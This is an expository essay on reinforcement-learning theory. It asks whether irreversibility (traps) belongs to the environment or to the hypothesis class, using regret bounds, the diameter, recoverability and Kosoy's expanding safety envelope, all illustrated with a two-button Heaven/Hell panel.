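# Whether irreversibility and learnability belong to the environment or to the hypothesis class

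## Environments, priors, regret and traps

Learning theory studies agents that have to act before they know how the world will respond. Most of its guarantees rest on trial and error, in which the agent tries something, sees what happens and does better the next time. This stops working where a single error is final. Learning theorists call an action a trap if it causes a loss of value that no later action can repair. Traps can make a set of possible worlds impossible to learn.

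A panel with two buttons, A and B, shows the difficulty. One button leads to Heaven, where the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other leads to Hell, where the reward is always 0. The agent cannot check which is which before pressing, and if it has pressed neither after a minute, it goes to Hell anyway. The agent could be in environment X, where A leads to Heaven, or in environment Y, where B does.

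Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, put this puzzle to Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the comments under Kosoy's *Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* in 2018. The agenda proposed to treat alignment as a problem in learning theory and to prove bounds on how much an agent can lose through ignorance. Traps were an obstacle to proving such bounds. Even AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and favours the simple ones, has no interesting bound, because the set of all computable environments is not learnable. Taylor objected that people avoid disasters such as nuclear war by thinking, and that a theory which needs a forgiving world misdescribes how they do it. Kosoy replied with the two buttons and asked what assumption could exclude X or Y. Taylor answered that none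 should, and proposed dropping the requirement that an agent do nearly as well as possible in every environment it considers.

Kosoy remarked in this exchange that whether there is a trap at all seems to depend on how one divides the agent's uncertainty into hypotheses. If a fair coin inside the panel decided which button is good, there would be one environment instead of two, and no trap. Kosoy concluded only that the question needed a lot more thought. She has since updated the programme in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). What an agent ought to do when there may be traps is still "a big open question" according to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an exposition of the standard theory and of a newer one that Kosoy helped to develop.

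### The definitions

The agent and the world take turns. At each step the agent chooses an action a from a finite set and receives an observation o from another finite set, and the sequence of actions and observations so far is the history h. An **environment** μ is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after any history and any next action:

μ(o | h, a)

The rule takes the whole history as input, so an environment's response can depend on anything that happened earlier. A lever that pays out only if the agent did not pull it last time is a valid environment, as is a panel whose buttons stop working after the first press.

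A **policy** π gives the probability that the agent takes each possible next action after any history, π(a | h). Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible sequence of actions and observations. This probability is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each observation.

Each observation carries a reward rₙ between 0 and 1. The agent's **discounted utility** is

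U = (1−γ) Σ γⁿ rₙ,  n = 0, 1, 2, …

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. The weights γⁿ add up to 1/(1−γ), and the factor in front cancels this, so that U always lies between 0 and 1. Endless Heaven is worth exactly 1 and endless Hell exactly 0, whatever γ is. It helps to think of 1/(1−γ) as the agent's horizon. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, and the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight.

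The **value** of an environment is the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in it:

V(μ, γ) = max over π of E[U | π, μ, γ]

This is what an agent could get if it knew μ from the start. X and Y both have value 1, since somebody who knew which panel it was would press the right button. **Regret** is the shortfall from that standard:

Reg(π, μ, γ) = V(μ, γ) − E[U | π, μ, γ]

The policy "press A" has regret 0 in X and regret 1 in Y. Regret therefore measures the reward lost by not knowing the environment, not how bad the environment is. In an environment where both buttons led to Hell, every policy would have regret 0.

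A **hypothesis class** H is the set of environments that the agent treats as possible, here {X, Y}. A **prior** ζ gives each of them a probability before the agent acts, say ½ each. **Bayesian regret** is regret averaged over the hypotheses with these weights:

BReg(π, ζ, γ) = Σ ζ(μ) Reg(π, μ, γ),  summed over all μ in H

"Press A" has a Bayesian regret of ½·0 + ½·1 = ½. The values V(μ, γ) in the regret do not depend on the policy, so minimising Bayesian regret is the same as maximising expected utility under the prior. A policy that does this is Bayes-optimal.

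There is another way to arrive at the Bayes-optimal policy. Averaging all the hypotheses with their prior probabilities produces a single environment, the mixture environment ζ*. After a history h it gives the next observation the probability

ζ*(o | h, a) = Σ ζ(μ | h) μ(o | h, a)

where ζ(μ | h) is the probability of μ once the agent has updated on h by Bayes' rule. For the panel, ζ* is an environment in which either button leads to Heaven with probability ½, and in which everything is certain after the first reward. The Bayes-optimal policy for ζ is simply the best policy for ζ*.

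A class H is **learnable** if there is a family of policies π(γ), one for each discount factor, such that

Reg(π(γ), μ, γ) → 0 as γ → 1, for every μ in H

The same family has to work in every member of the class, although regret may vanish much more slowly in some members than in others. For a class that is finite or countably infinite, and a prior that gives every member a positive probability, a family of policies learns the class exactly when its Bayesian regret goes to zero. Regret is never negative, so its weighted average can go to zero only if the regret in every member does. Conversely, if the regret in every member goes to zero, so does the average, because regret never exceeds 1 and the far tail of an infinite class has arbitrarily little total weight. The class {X, Y} is not learnable, because a policy loses in one environment whatever it gains in the other.

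All of this concerns the members of H. **Realizability** is the assumption that the true environment is one of them. Without it, an agent can have low regret on the class and still do badly in the true environment. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which the class contains only bandits, environments where each observation depends on the current action and on nothing earlier. One action is clearly worse than the other, and the agent plays it as long as its observations strictly alternate (0, 1, 0, 1), then switches permanently when the pattern breaks. In any bandit, the probability of twenty such observations in a row is at most about one in a million, so the agent's regret is tiny everywhere in the class. But in an environment outside the class where the observations always alternate, the agent plays the worse action forever.

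The assumption is also hard to satisfy, because an agent cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains the agent itself. If it could, it might look up what the model predicts it will do and then do the opposite.

### Why the horizon has to grow

Exploring costs something, and for a fixed γ regret cannot usually be zero. The definition of learnability lets γ approach 1 because a fixed period of exploration then becomes cheap. If the agent spends its first m steps finding out where it is, and earns nothing at all meanwhile, it loses at most

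(1−γ)(1 + γ + … + γᵐ⁻¹) = 1 − γᵐ

For m = 100, this is about 63% of all attainable utility at γ = 0.99, 9.5% at γ = 0.999 and 1% at γ = 0.9999.

Suppose the panel instead let the agent press again at every step, with each press deciding the reward for that step only. An agent that presses A once, and switches permanently to B if the reward is 0, has regret 0 when A is the good button and 1−γ when B is. Both regrets go to zero as γ goes to 1, so the modified pair of environments is learnable. In the original panel, pressing A first when B is the good button gives regret 1 at every γ, because the agent stays in Hell however long the horizon is.

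An alternative is to require that the agent's behaviour eventually become optimal, with the discount held fixed. Kosoy objects that such a standard gives up most of the utility, and the panel supports her objection. An agent in Hell behaves optimally from the second step onwards, because it could do no better there. It would therefore meet a criterion based only on late behaviour, but not one based on regret counted from the first step.

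### One policy for every horizon, or one policy for each

The definition's use of a family of policies π(γ) matters a good deal once traps are possible. Much work on regret instead studies a single fixed policy, called anytime, which has to do well however long it runs. Its regret after t steps is the difference between the best attainable sum of undiscounted rewards and its own. Suppose the policy has some fixed chance p of entering a trap, after which it loses reward at every step. Its regret then grows in proportion to pt, so its average loss per step does not tend to zero, however small p is.

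Kosoy uses what she calls a metapolicy, a rule that picks a policy given the horizon t. She writes the discount factor γ as e^(−1/t), so t ≈ 1/(1−γ) when t is large. The chance of a trap, p(t), can now depend on t. If p(t) shrinks towards zero as t grows, then p(t)·t grows more slowly than t, and the average loss does vanish.

A change to the panel shows how much this allows. Suppose there is no time limit, the agent earns nothing until it presses a button, and at each step a gauge points to the good button with probability 0.6. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the chance that the majority of k readings points the wrong way is at most e^(−0.02k). An agent that knows its horizon t can therefore reduce its chance of error to 1/t by taking about 50 ln t readings. It loses that many steps to reading and, on average, at most one more step's worth of reward to the risk of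 Hell. For a horizon of 1,000 steps, it needs 346 readings, more than a third of the horizon. For a million steps, it needs 691, less than 0.1% of the horizon.

No anytime policy can match this. Any finite run of readings is possible in both versions of the panel, so a policy that ever presses a button has some fixed chance of pressing the wrong one in at least one version, and a policy that never presses earns nothing. With the gauge, the two environments are therefore learnable in Kosoy's sense, even though every anytime policy has regret proportional to t in at least one of them.

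The distinction came up when a reader questioned Kosoy's results on agents that can hand control to a human advisor. The reader argued that regret must be linear, because the advisor only tends towards good actions and so will sometimes choose a trap. Kosoy answered that this would be true of an anytime policy, but that her policies depend on t. In her toy case, a class of six environments that differ only in which action is which, the agent hands over control for on the order of t^(2/3) steps, notes which action the advisor chooses most often, and takes that action from then on. Ignoring constants, this is 100 steps out of 1,000, or 10,000 out of a million. The proof also needs an advisor who becomes more reliable as t grows, so the risk shrinks partly because of an assumption about the human.

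### Four views

On one view, irreversibility belongs to the environment, because whether Hell has an exit depends on how the world works, not on anyone's beliefs. On another, learnability belongs to the hypothesis class, because X and Y are each trivially learnable alone but not as a pair. Kosoy's remark about the coin suggests a third view, that both depend on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. The same probabilities for everything the agent might see can then contain a trap under one division and none under another. Those who, like Taylor, prefer maximising expected utility to seeking regret bounds can say that only the mixture matters, because the Bayes-optimal policy is the same however one divides it.

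## The view that irreversibility is a fact about the environment

Solid mathematics supports the view that irreversibility belongs to the environment. In the standard model of learning theory, what an agent can undo is well defined, and it limits how much the agent can lose by learning.

### Which states the agent can reach

A **Markov decision process** is an environment whose response depends only on its current state, which the agent can see. It has S states and A actions, both finite. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward with mean r(s, a), and the process moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a).

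Without the time limit, environment X is a process with three states: the panel, Heaven and Hell. Button A moves the agent from the panel to Heaven, button B moves it to Hell, and after that every action leaves it where it is. Whether an agent can get from Hell to Heaven depends only on which transitions have positive probability under the rule p, not on the agent's prior or the rewards.

A process is **communicating** if, for every pair of states s and s′, some policy takes the agent from s to s′ with probability 1. It is **weakly communicating** if this holds within one set of states and every policy eventually leaves all other states for good. A weakly communicating process can therefore contain an irreversible transition, as long as every policy eventually makes it. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contains a toy example with one state that every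 policy leaves for good. The panel is not even weakly communicating, because the agent's choice determines which of two places it never leaves.

### The diameter

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a number that measures how hard it is to get around in a process. The **diameter** is the average length of the longest necessary journey:

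D = max over s, s′ of min over π of E[steps from s to s′ under π]

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a finite process has a finite diameter exactly when it is communicating. The panel has an infinite diameter, since no policy leads from Hell to Heaven.

Suppose that at each step in Hell the agent has a 1% chance of returning to the panel, and that one of the buttons in Heaven also takes it there. The longest journey is now from Hell to Heaven. It takes 100 steps on average to reach the panel and one more to press the right button, so D = 101.

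A finite diameter limits the cost of every mistake. An agent in a bad state s can travel to a good state s′ and carry on as if it had started there. If the journey takes T steps, the delay costs at most 1 − γᵀ, which is never more than (1−γ)T. The average of T is at most D, so for any two states

V(s′) − V(s) ≤ (1−γ)D

In the panel with an exit, an agent in Hell instead of Heaven loses at most 10.1% of all attainable utility at γ = 0.999 and at most 1.01% at γ = 0.9999.

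Learnability follows in a few steps. Take a finite class of communicating processes, and let the agent spend its first m steps trying every action in every state. This costs it at most (1−γ)m in missed reward, and at most (1−γ)D for ending up in the wrong place. It then follows the best policy for whichever process fits its observations best. If e(m) is the probability that it picks a wrong one, its regret is at most

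(1−γ)(m + D) + e(m)

With more observations, e(m) goes to zero. If m grows with the horizon but more slowly, the whole expression also goes to zero. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states a more general form of the theorem, in which any class of finite communicating processes is learnable, even if the agent sees only part of the state.

### The regret bound, and how a trap empties it

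Jaksch and colleagues also worked out how fast an agent can learn. Their algorithm, UCRL2, starts out knowing only the number of states and actions. It keeps track of all the processes that are still plausible given its observations, picks the one with the highest attainable average reward, and follows the best policy for that process. Once it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state, it recalculates. Regret here is undiscounted, and the benchmark is T times the best attainable average reward. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

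D · S · √(A·T)

This grows more slowly than T, so the loss per step goes to zero. In the conference version of the paper, which has the same title, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner explain that D appears because exploring can take the agent to a bad part of the process, and it then needs about D steps to get back. Their proof uses the travelling argument above. Since no state can be worse than another by more than D steps' worth of reward, an error in an estimated transition probability reduces the agent's reward by at most D times the size of the error.

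Rewards never exceed 1, so regret after T steps cannot exceed T. The bound is therefore informative only once D·S·√(A·T) is below T, which happens when T is greater than D²S²A. For the panel with an exit, this takes about 184,000 steps. If the chance of escape is 0.1% instead of 1%, D rises to 1,001 and it takes 18 million steps. If there is no escape, D is infinite and the bound never becomes informative. The benchmark also fails in the original panel, because the best attainable average reward is 1 from Heaven and 0 from Hell, whereas in a communicating process it is the same from every starting state.

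An agent at the panel would do far better than this bound, because it learns everything from a single wrong press. But Jaksch and colleagues proved that any algorithm, not just UCRL2, has expected regret at least of order √(DSAT) on some processes. Later improved bounds still depend on the diameter. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) reduced the upper bound to order √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow a single action. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still assumes that the process is communicating, and includes a bound that grows with the cube of D.

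The diameter D can be infinite even when there is no trap, because it covers every pair of states, including pairs the agent has no reason to travel between. *REGAL* (2012) extends the regret bound to weakly communicating processes by replacing D with a smaller quantity, the span of the optimal bias. This is the most total reward an optimal agent can gain over the long run by starting in one state instead of another.

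*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example in which the diameter and the span differ sharply. When ε is positive, a better region is 1/ε steps away on average, and the agent can achieve an average reward of 1. When ε is zero, the region is unreachable, so the diameter is infinite, but the span is only ½. The best average reward is then ½, and the agent has lost nothing because it could never have done better. Its ignorance still adds to its regret, because it cannot distinguish an unreachable region from a very remote one. The paper proves that without prior knowledge of the span, no efficient algorithm can keep its regret logarithmic when the diameter is infinite. An algorithm can still achieve regret that grows like √T, in which case its loss per step vanishes over time.

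### Recoverability without states

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, did without finite states altogether. They allowed any countable class of environments, including ones that respond to the whole history. Such a class can contain traps, so they needed a condition to take the place of communication. They call an environment ν **recoverable** if

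max over π of | E[V(hₜ) | π*, ν] − E[V(hₜ) | π, ν] | → 0 as t → ∞

Here π* is the optimal policy for ν, and V(hₜ) is the highest value the agent can still reach after t steps. The condition compares an agent that has behaved optimally from the beginning with one that has followed the worst possible policy and switches to the optimal one at time t. In a recoverable environment, the difference between the values they can still reach tends to 0 as t grows, but in the original panel it is 1 at every t.

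Leike and colleagues proved that in a recoverable environment, under mild conditions on the discounting, every policy whose value converges on average to the optimum has regret that grows more slowly than time. One such policy is posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Without recoverability, convergence is of little use. They point out that an agent that is certain to become optimal in every environment has to explore all the traps, in case one contains hidden treasure.

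This condition, like the diameter, does not refer to a prior or a hypothesis class, but it does depend on the discounting. Suppose an agent in the panel with a 1% exit always plans about 100 steps ahead. Whenever it is in Hell, it has lost about half of the attainable value, however many steps have passed. So with a fixed discount factor, even communicating processes can fail the condition. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest a discount function under which the horizon grows roughly in proportion to √t, which makes every weakly communicating process with finitely many states recoverable. Letting γ approach 1 serves the same purpose in Kosoy's definition of learnability.

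### Two meanings of "trap"

Kosoy and Taylor discovered in their 2018 exchange that they had been using the word "trap" differently. Kosoy had said that considering only environments in which some base policy avoids traps is not very restrictive. Taylor, who took a trap to be a set of states that one cannot leave, objected that this would exclude every environment in which the second law of thermodynamics holds. Entropy does not decrease in a closed system, so the system cannot return from a high-entropy state to a low-entropy one.

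Kosoy replied that she meant, to a first approximation, an action that loses long-term value in expectation. To write this down, let V(h, γ) be the highest value the agent can reach after history h, and Q(h, a, γ) the highest value it can reach if its next action is a. The action a is a trap if

V(h, γ) − Q(h, a, γ) does not go to 0 as γ → 1

The optimal action never meets this condition, so an agent always has at least one action that is not a trap. But even a 1% chance of Hell makes an action a trap if Heaven is otherwise certain, because the expected loss of 0.01 does not shrink as the horizon grows.

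| Case | States one cannot leave? | Action that loses long-term value? |
|---|---|---|
| Hell without an exit | Yes | Yes, pressing the wrong button |
| Hell with a 1% exit | No | No |
| One-way door between two equally good rooms | Yes | No |
| Burning one match out of an endless supply | Yes | No |
| Heat death of the universe | Yes | No, every action leads there |

Taylor's definition comes closer to making irreversibility depend only on the transition rule, but it makes almost everything a trap. Kosoy's definition also depends on the rewards. This does little to weaken the view that irreversibility is a fact about the environment, since the environment also supplies the agent's rewards. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* combines the two definitions, defining a trap as a state that forces regret to stay bounded away from zero.

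The second law of thermodynamics is much less of a problem under Kosoy's definition. A burnt match cannot be restored, but an agent loses nothing in the long run if there are more matches. Kosoy granted Taylor that macroscopic physics is irreversible, but suggested that it might still be effectively reversible for an agent with a lasting source of low entropy, such as the sun. One could also allow irreversible changes that stay local, provided there is enough room elsewhere.

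Heat death is a harder case, and Kosoy herself raised it as one where her definition is not very useful, because a state that nobody can escape or avoid makes every action equally good in the long run. Suppose that all rewards in the panel example stop after a million steps, whatever the agent does. The right button is then worth 1 − γ^1,000,000 and the wrong one 0. The difference is almost 1 at a horizon of a thousand steps, about 0.63 at a million, and about 0.01 at a hundred million. It approaches 0 as the horizon grows, so neither button counts as a trap, even though an agent that presses the wrong one still loses a million steps of Heaven. The pair {X, Y} also becomes trivially learnable, because all policies have the same utility in the limit.

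### Traps at a fixed horizon

Kosoy's answer was to stop taking the limit. She compared this to the study of algorithms, where researchers usually start with how running time grows but ultimately care about inputs of a particular size. At a fixed discount factor, a trap is an action that loses a substantial fraction of the value. This definition deals with heat death, since at a horizon of a hundred million steps only 1% of utility is left to gain, but pressing the wrong button loses all of it.

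The price is that "substantial" has no natural threshold. If an agent stays in Hell for L steps on average and its horizon is H steps, a wrong press loses a fraction of roughly

L / (L + H)

For L = 10,000 this is 99% at a horizon of 100 steps, 50% at 10,000 and 1% at a million. The transition rule is the same in all three cases. Only the agent's planning horizon differs, and that is not a fact about the environment. A slightly weaker version of the view is consistent with this result. In that version, the environment fixes how long recovery takes, and the agent's horizon determines how much that matters.

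Kosoy calls costly but reversible mistakes **quasi-traps**, because they act like traps on short timescales. They are also one reason she is dissatisfied with the known regret bounds. When a bound depends on the diameter or the span, the worst possible mistake determines the whole guarantee. If a single pit that takes a million steps to climb out of is added to a harmless world, the diameter D becomes at least a million. The bound for UCRL2 is then uninformative for more than a trillion steps, even if the pit has a clear warning sign beside it, because the diameter doesn't depend on how easily the agent could have foreseen the mistake.

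### Reversibility in recent work on agents

People who build agents still measure reversibility as a property of states and actions. For *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) built simulated robot tasks with a parameter, ρ, that ranges from 0, where the robot can recover from almost anything, to 1, where the irreversible region is largest. To label a state, they save the simulation, search for a way back to the starting conditions, and then restore the saved state. A failed search does not prove that there is no way back, so they may label too many states as irrecoverable.

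Their comparison of twin tasks is better evidence. In one navigation task, a force stronger than the robot's motors pulls it into a sink. The twin has the same layout, but the pull is only 80% of the force the robot can exert. With the dial at 1, three methods of learning without resets got stuck in nearly every run of the first task and in none of the second. The algorithms were the same, so the difference must come from the environment. Another agent, which planned with a learned model of the world, got stuck while exploring but eventually found a way to cross the sink at speed. The sink was still inescapable, but the agent had learned how to avoid getting caught in it.

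In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) train a planner to estimate the travel time between two states separately for each direction, much as in the definition of the diameter. The planner learns that falling through thin ice takes one step and getting back takes very many. It learns this from recorded episodes in which nobody climbs out, so it cannot distinguish an impossible return from one that nobody has tried.

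Whether a software agent can reverse an action depends on more than the action itself. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the tool calls of AI agents into five classes, from R0 (which includes reading data) to R4 (which includes sending content to outsiders). An edit counts as exactly reversible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent's principal has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The same edit can therefore be reversible in one deployment and not in another. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the paper's draft ratings with AI assistance, only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the drafts, partly because of different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could undo it. Records, authority and exposure to outsiders are still facts about the agent's situation and don't depend on its prior, although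 somebody has to decide how much of that situation to include in the "state".

### A sufficient condition

A theorem supports this view. If every environment in a class is a communicating process with finitely many states, the class is learnable, however the agent distributes its prior among them. With infinitely many states, a class can be unlearnable even if no member contains a trap. The converse is false. Environment X has an infinite diameter but is trivially learnable on its own. Larger classes with traps can also be learnable if the agent can safely find out where the traps are.

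## The view that learnability is a fact about the hypothesis class

Besides the point about the word "trap", Kosoy gave a more basic answer to Taylor's objection about the second law of thermodynamics, which was that learnability cannot exclude any particular environment, because a class with only one member is always learnable. The agent follows the best policy for that member and has regret 0 at every discount factor, however many traps there are. A minefield with one safe path is learnable if it is the only hypothesis, since the agent already knows the path.

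### Why no policy learns both X and Y

X and Y look exactly alike until the agent presses a button, so it behaves the same way in both up to that point. Let p be the probability that it presses A first, and q the probability that it presses B first. These add up to at most 1, and to less if the agent sometimes lets the minute run out. In X the agent earns nothing unless it presses A first, so its regret there is at least 1 − p. In Y its regret is at least 1 − q. Therefore

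Reg(π, X, γ) + Reg(π, Y, γ) ≥ 2 − (p + q) ≥ 1

For any policy, even a randomized one, and any horizon, at least one of the two regrets is ½ or more, so they cannot both go to zero.

The class is unlearnable because it contains both X and Y, and removing either one makes it learnable. X can also belong to a much larger learnable class, because an agent that always presses A learns every environment in which A leads to Heaven, whatever B does. There is no largest learnable class, since {X} and {Y} are each learnable but no learnable class contains both X and Y.

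A class can be unlearnable even when every pair of environments in it is learnable. Suppose that the panel has three buttons, one leading to Hell and two to Heaven, and that the class has one environment for each possible bad button. Any two of these environments are learnable together, because the agent can press the button that is good in both. The full class is not learnable, because whichever button the agent presses is bad in one of the three environments. The three regrets therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least ⅓.

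### Two theorems

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that a countable class of hypotheses is learnable if every finite subset of it is. So when conflicts between hypotheses make a countable class unlearnable, they already make some finite subset of it unlearnable.

The proof builds one family of policies out of many. Given a list of the environments μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, for each n some family πₙ learns the first n. At a given γ, the agent uses πₙ for the largest n at which πₙ has regret of at most 1/n in each of the first n environments. (If there is no largest n, it can use any such n that grows with the horizon.) This n grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so every environment is eventually among the first n, and from then on the regret in it is at most 1/n.

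An endless row of buttons, one step apart, illustrates the theorem. Exactly one button leads to Hell and all the others lead to Heaven. This is the three-button panel with infinitely many buttons, but unlike the panel, it is learnable. If the agent knows that the bad button is on some finite list, it can walk past every button on the list and press the next one. To learn the whole class, an agent with horizon t walks to roughly the √t-th button and presses that. With a horizon of a million steps, it walks 1,000 steps, which gives up about 0.1% of attainable utility, and it goes to Hell only if button 1,000 is the bad one. In any fixed environment, the agent avoids Hell once the horizon is long enough. But learnability doesn't guarantee that any single horizon is long enough for every environment in the class. Here, at every horizon, the agent loses everything in some environment.

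The second theorem is the familiar equivalence between learning a class and having Bayesian regret that goes to zero, for any prior that gives every member a positive probability. The same reasoning bounds the regret in each hypothesis:

Reg(π, μ, γ) ≤ BReg(π, ζ, γ) / ζ(μ)

A Bayesian regret of 0.001 guarantees a regret of at most 0.01 under a hypothesis with a prior probability of 10%, but it gives no guarantee under a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.1%.

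Because the equivalence holds for every such prior, whether a class is learnable depends on which environments the agent considers possible, not on how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it is in X. Pressing A then has a Bayesian regret of only 0.01, but the regret stays the same at every horizon, so {X, Y} is no more learnable than it was at even odds. This independence from the exact probabilities is probably the best argument for placing learnability in the hypothesis class.

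It also follows that if any family of policies learns a class, the Bayes-optimal policies do, since no other policy has lower Bayesian regret. This result predates Kosoy's programme. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter called policies self-optimizing if their average reward over m steps approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class as m grows. He proved that the Bayes-optimal policies have this property if any policies do.

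Hutter's version counts rewards from the first step and allows a different policy for each lifespan m, so it is nearly Kosoy's definition of learnability with a fixed lifespan in place of a discount factor. Hutter found the separate policies unattractive and then proved a second theorem about a single policy, but that theorem compares values from whatever history the agent has already reached.

Hutter also proved that a Bayes-optimal policy is always Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This holds for unlearnable classes too, but there Pareto-optimality can rule out very few policies. On the panel, pressing A immediately, pressing B immediately and tossing a coin to choose between them are all Pareto-optimal.

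### Judging the agent only from where it stands

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, turned the comparison from the history reached into a standard of its own. A policy π is **strongly asymptotically optimal** in a class if, for every environment in it,

V(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

Here hₜ is the history the agent has produced, V(hₜ) is the best value still attainable from there, and V^π(hₜ) is the value that π will attain. The weak version requires only that the average of the differences V(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) go to zero.

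Only late behaviour matters here, so {X, Y} poses no difficulty. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, and they suspect that learning in environments with traps always has this problem.

The standard is still hard to meet in a large class. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount function. In their example, "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". In another environment, identical until then, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever, but this agent never discovers it. The proof doesn't cover agents that explore at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*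 (2019) presents one, called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Inq meets the strong standard in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded.

Meeting the standard is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, assumed that the true environment offers no way to obtain near-maximal value forever. Under that assumption, they considered any event and any agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. They proved that, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent eventually runs out of recognisable opportunities to cause it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, as they put it, incapacitated. They proved a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

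Their proof turns the remark by Leike and colleagues about hidden treasure into an argument. If the agent tries some course of action only finitely often, there is a computable environment that agrees with everything it has seen and in which one more attempt leads to Heaven. The agent has to do well there too, so it must keep trying. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is 37%, and its chance of surviving 500 is 0.7%. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An agent that met this standard would have to try it.

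Cohen and colleagues conclude that the standard is wrong, and propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. One could equally attribute the problem to the hypothesis class, since a smaller class need not include, for every dangerous action, an environment where that action leads to Heaven.

### A learnable class with traps

Suppose a sign beside the panel correctly shows the good button, and the agent can spend one step reading it. There are again two environments, one in which the sign shows A and A is good, and one in which it shows B and B is good. An agent that reads the sign and presses the button shown has regret 1 − γ in both environments, for the one step without reward, so the class is learnable. Both environments still contain a trap and have infinite diameter, so the theorem about communicating processes does not apply to this class.

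Computer scientists who verify software and controllers study a similar problem. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) considers finitely many decision processes that share their states and actions but differ in their transitions, and asks whether one policy reaches a target with probability 1 in all of them. In one example, there are three environments, and each of three guesses leads to the target in only one of them. The agent can still reach the target with probability 1, because two other actions let it work out which environment it is in before it guesses.

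The sign has to be completely reliable, though. If the painter had a 1% chance of getting it wrong, the agent's average regret over the two environments would be at least 0.01 at every horizon. Rereading the sign would not help because, unlike the gauge, it gives no new evidence on a second reading. Now suppose that the sign is correct, but the agent also considers a third environment, in which the sign shows A and B is good. An agent that reads "A" then faces the same problem as with the original panel, so the class is unlearnable even if the third hypothesis has a probability of one in a million. The remaining Bayesian regret is also only about one in a million. An engineer would surely care more about that number than about the word "unlearnable", but the definition of learnability does not take it into account.

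### The expanding safety envelope

Kosoy has proposed a general procedure for cases like the sign, which she calls the **expanding safety envelope**. Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe in each state if the hypothesis is true, meaning that they lose no long-term value. For every state, the list must include at least one action that is optimal at all discount factors close enough to 1. The procedure then runs as follows:

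1. The agent acts at random, using only actions that every remaining hypothesis lists as safe. If there are none, it has failed.
2. It eventually settles into some set of states and learns how the environment behaves there.
3. It discards the hypotheses that its observations contradict. The remaining lists may now have more actions in common, in which case it explores again with the larger set.

At the panel with the reliable sign, one hypothesis lists reading the sign and pressing A, and the other lists reading the sign and pressing B. Reading is the only action on both lists, so it is the only one the agent can take. Doing so eliminates one hypothesis and makes the correct button available. Without the sign, the two lists have no action in common, and the agent fails at the first step.

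Kosoy argues that one can work out in advance whether the procedure will succeed, in time polynomial in the number of states and hypotheses. She also hopes the procedure will lead to better regret bounds for serious but reversible mistakes. The pit with a warning sign made the diameter very large, but an agent that explores only where it knows it is safe would read the warning and stay out. Kosoy has asked what regret bounds one can prove for the procedure.

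### How hard it is to tell whether a class is learnable

A test of this kind is valuable because there is probably no fast general test. Kosoy states that checking whether a prior is learnable is NP-hard, so a fast way to do it would also give fast solutions to many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. She states this without proof, but it can be proved with a short construction.

Deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a set, where a clause is a condition such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", is a standard NP-hard problem. The problem can be turned into a corridor with one room for each variable. In each room the agent chooses "true" or "false" and moves on, and it can never go back. Each clause defines one environment, in which the agent goes to Heaven as soon as it makes a choice that satisfies the clause, and to Hell if it reaches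 the end without making one.

The agent sees the same rooms in every environment until it reaches Heaven, so its policy is in effect an assignment of true and false, possibly a random one. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, an agent that follows it reaches Heaven in every environment, and the class is learnable. If none does, every assignment leads to Hell in at least one environment. The regrets then add up to at least about 1 at long horizons, so with m clauses, one of them is at least about 1/m. A fast test for learnability would therefore be a fast test for satisfiability. Kosoy's post *computational complexity of rl with traps* mentions a gap of the same order for the related problem of computing a Bayes-optimal policy in deterministic environments with traps.

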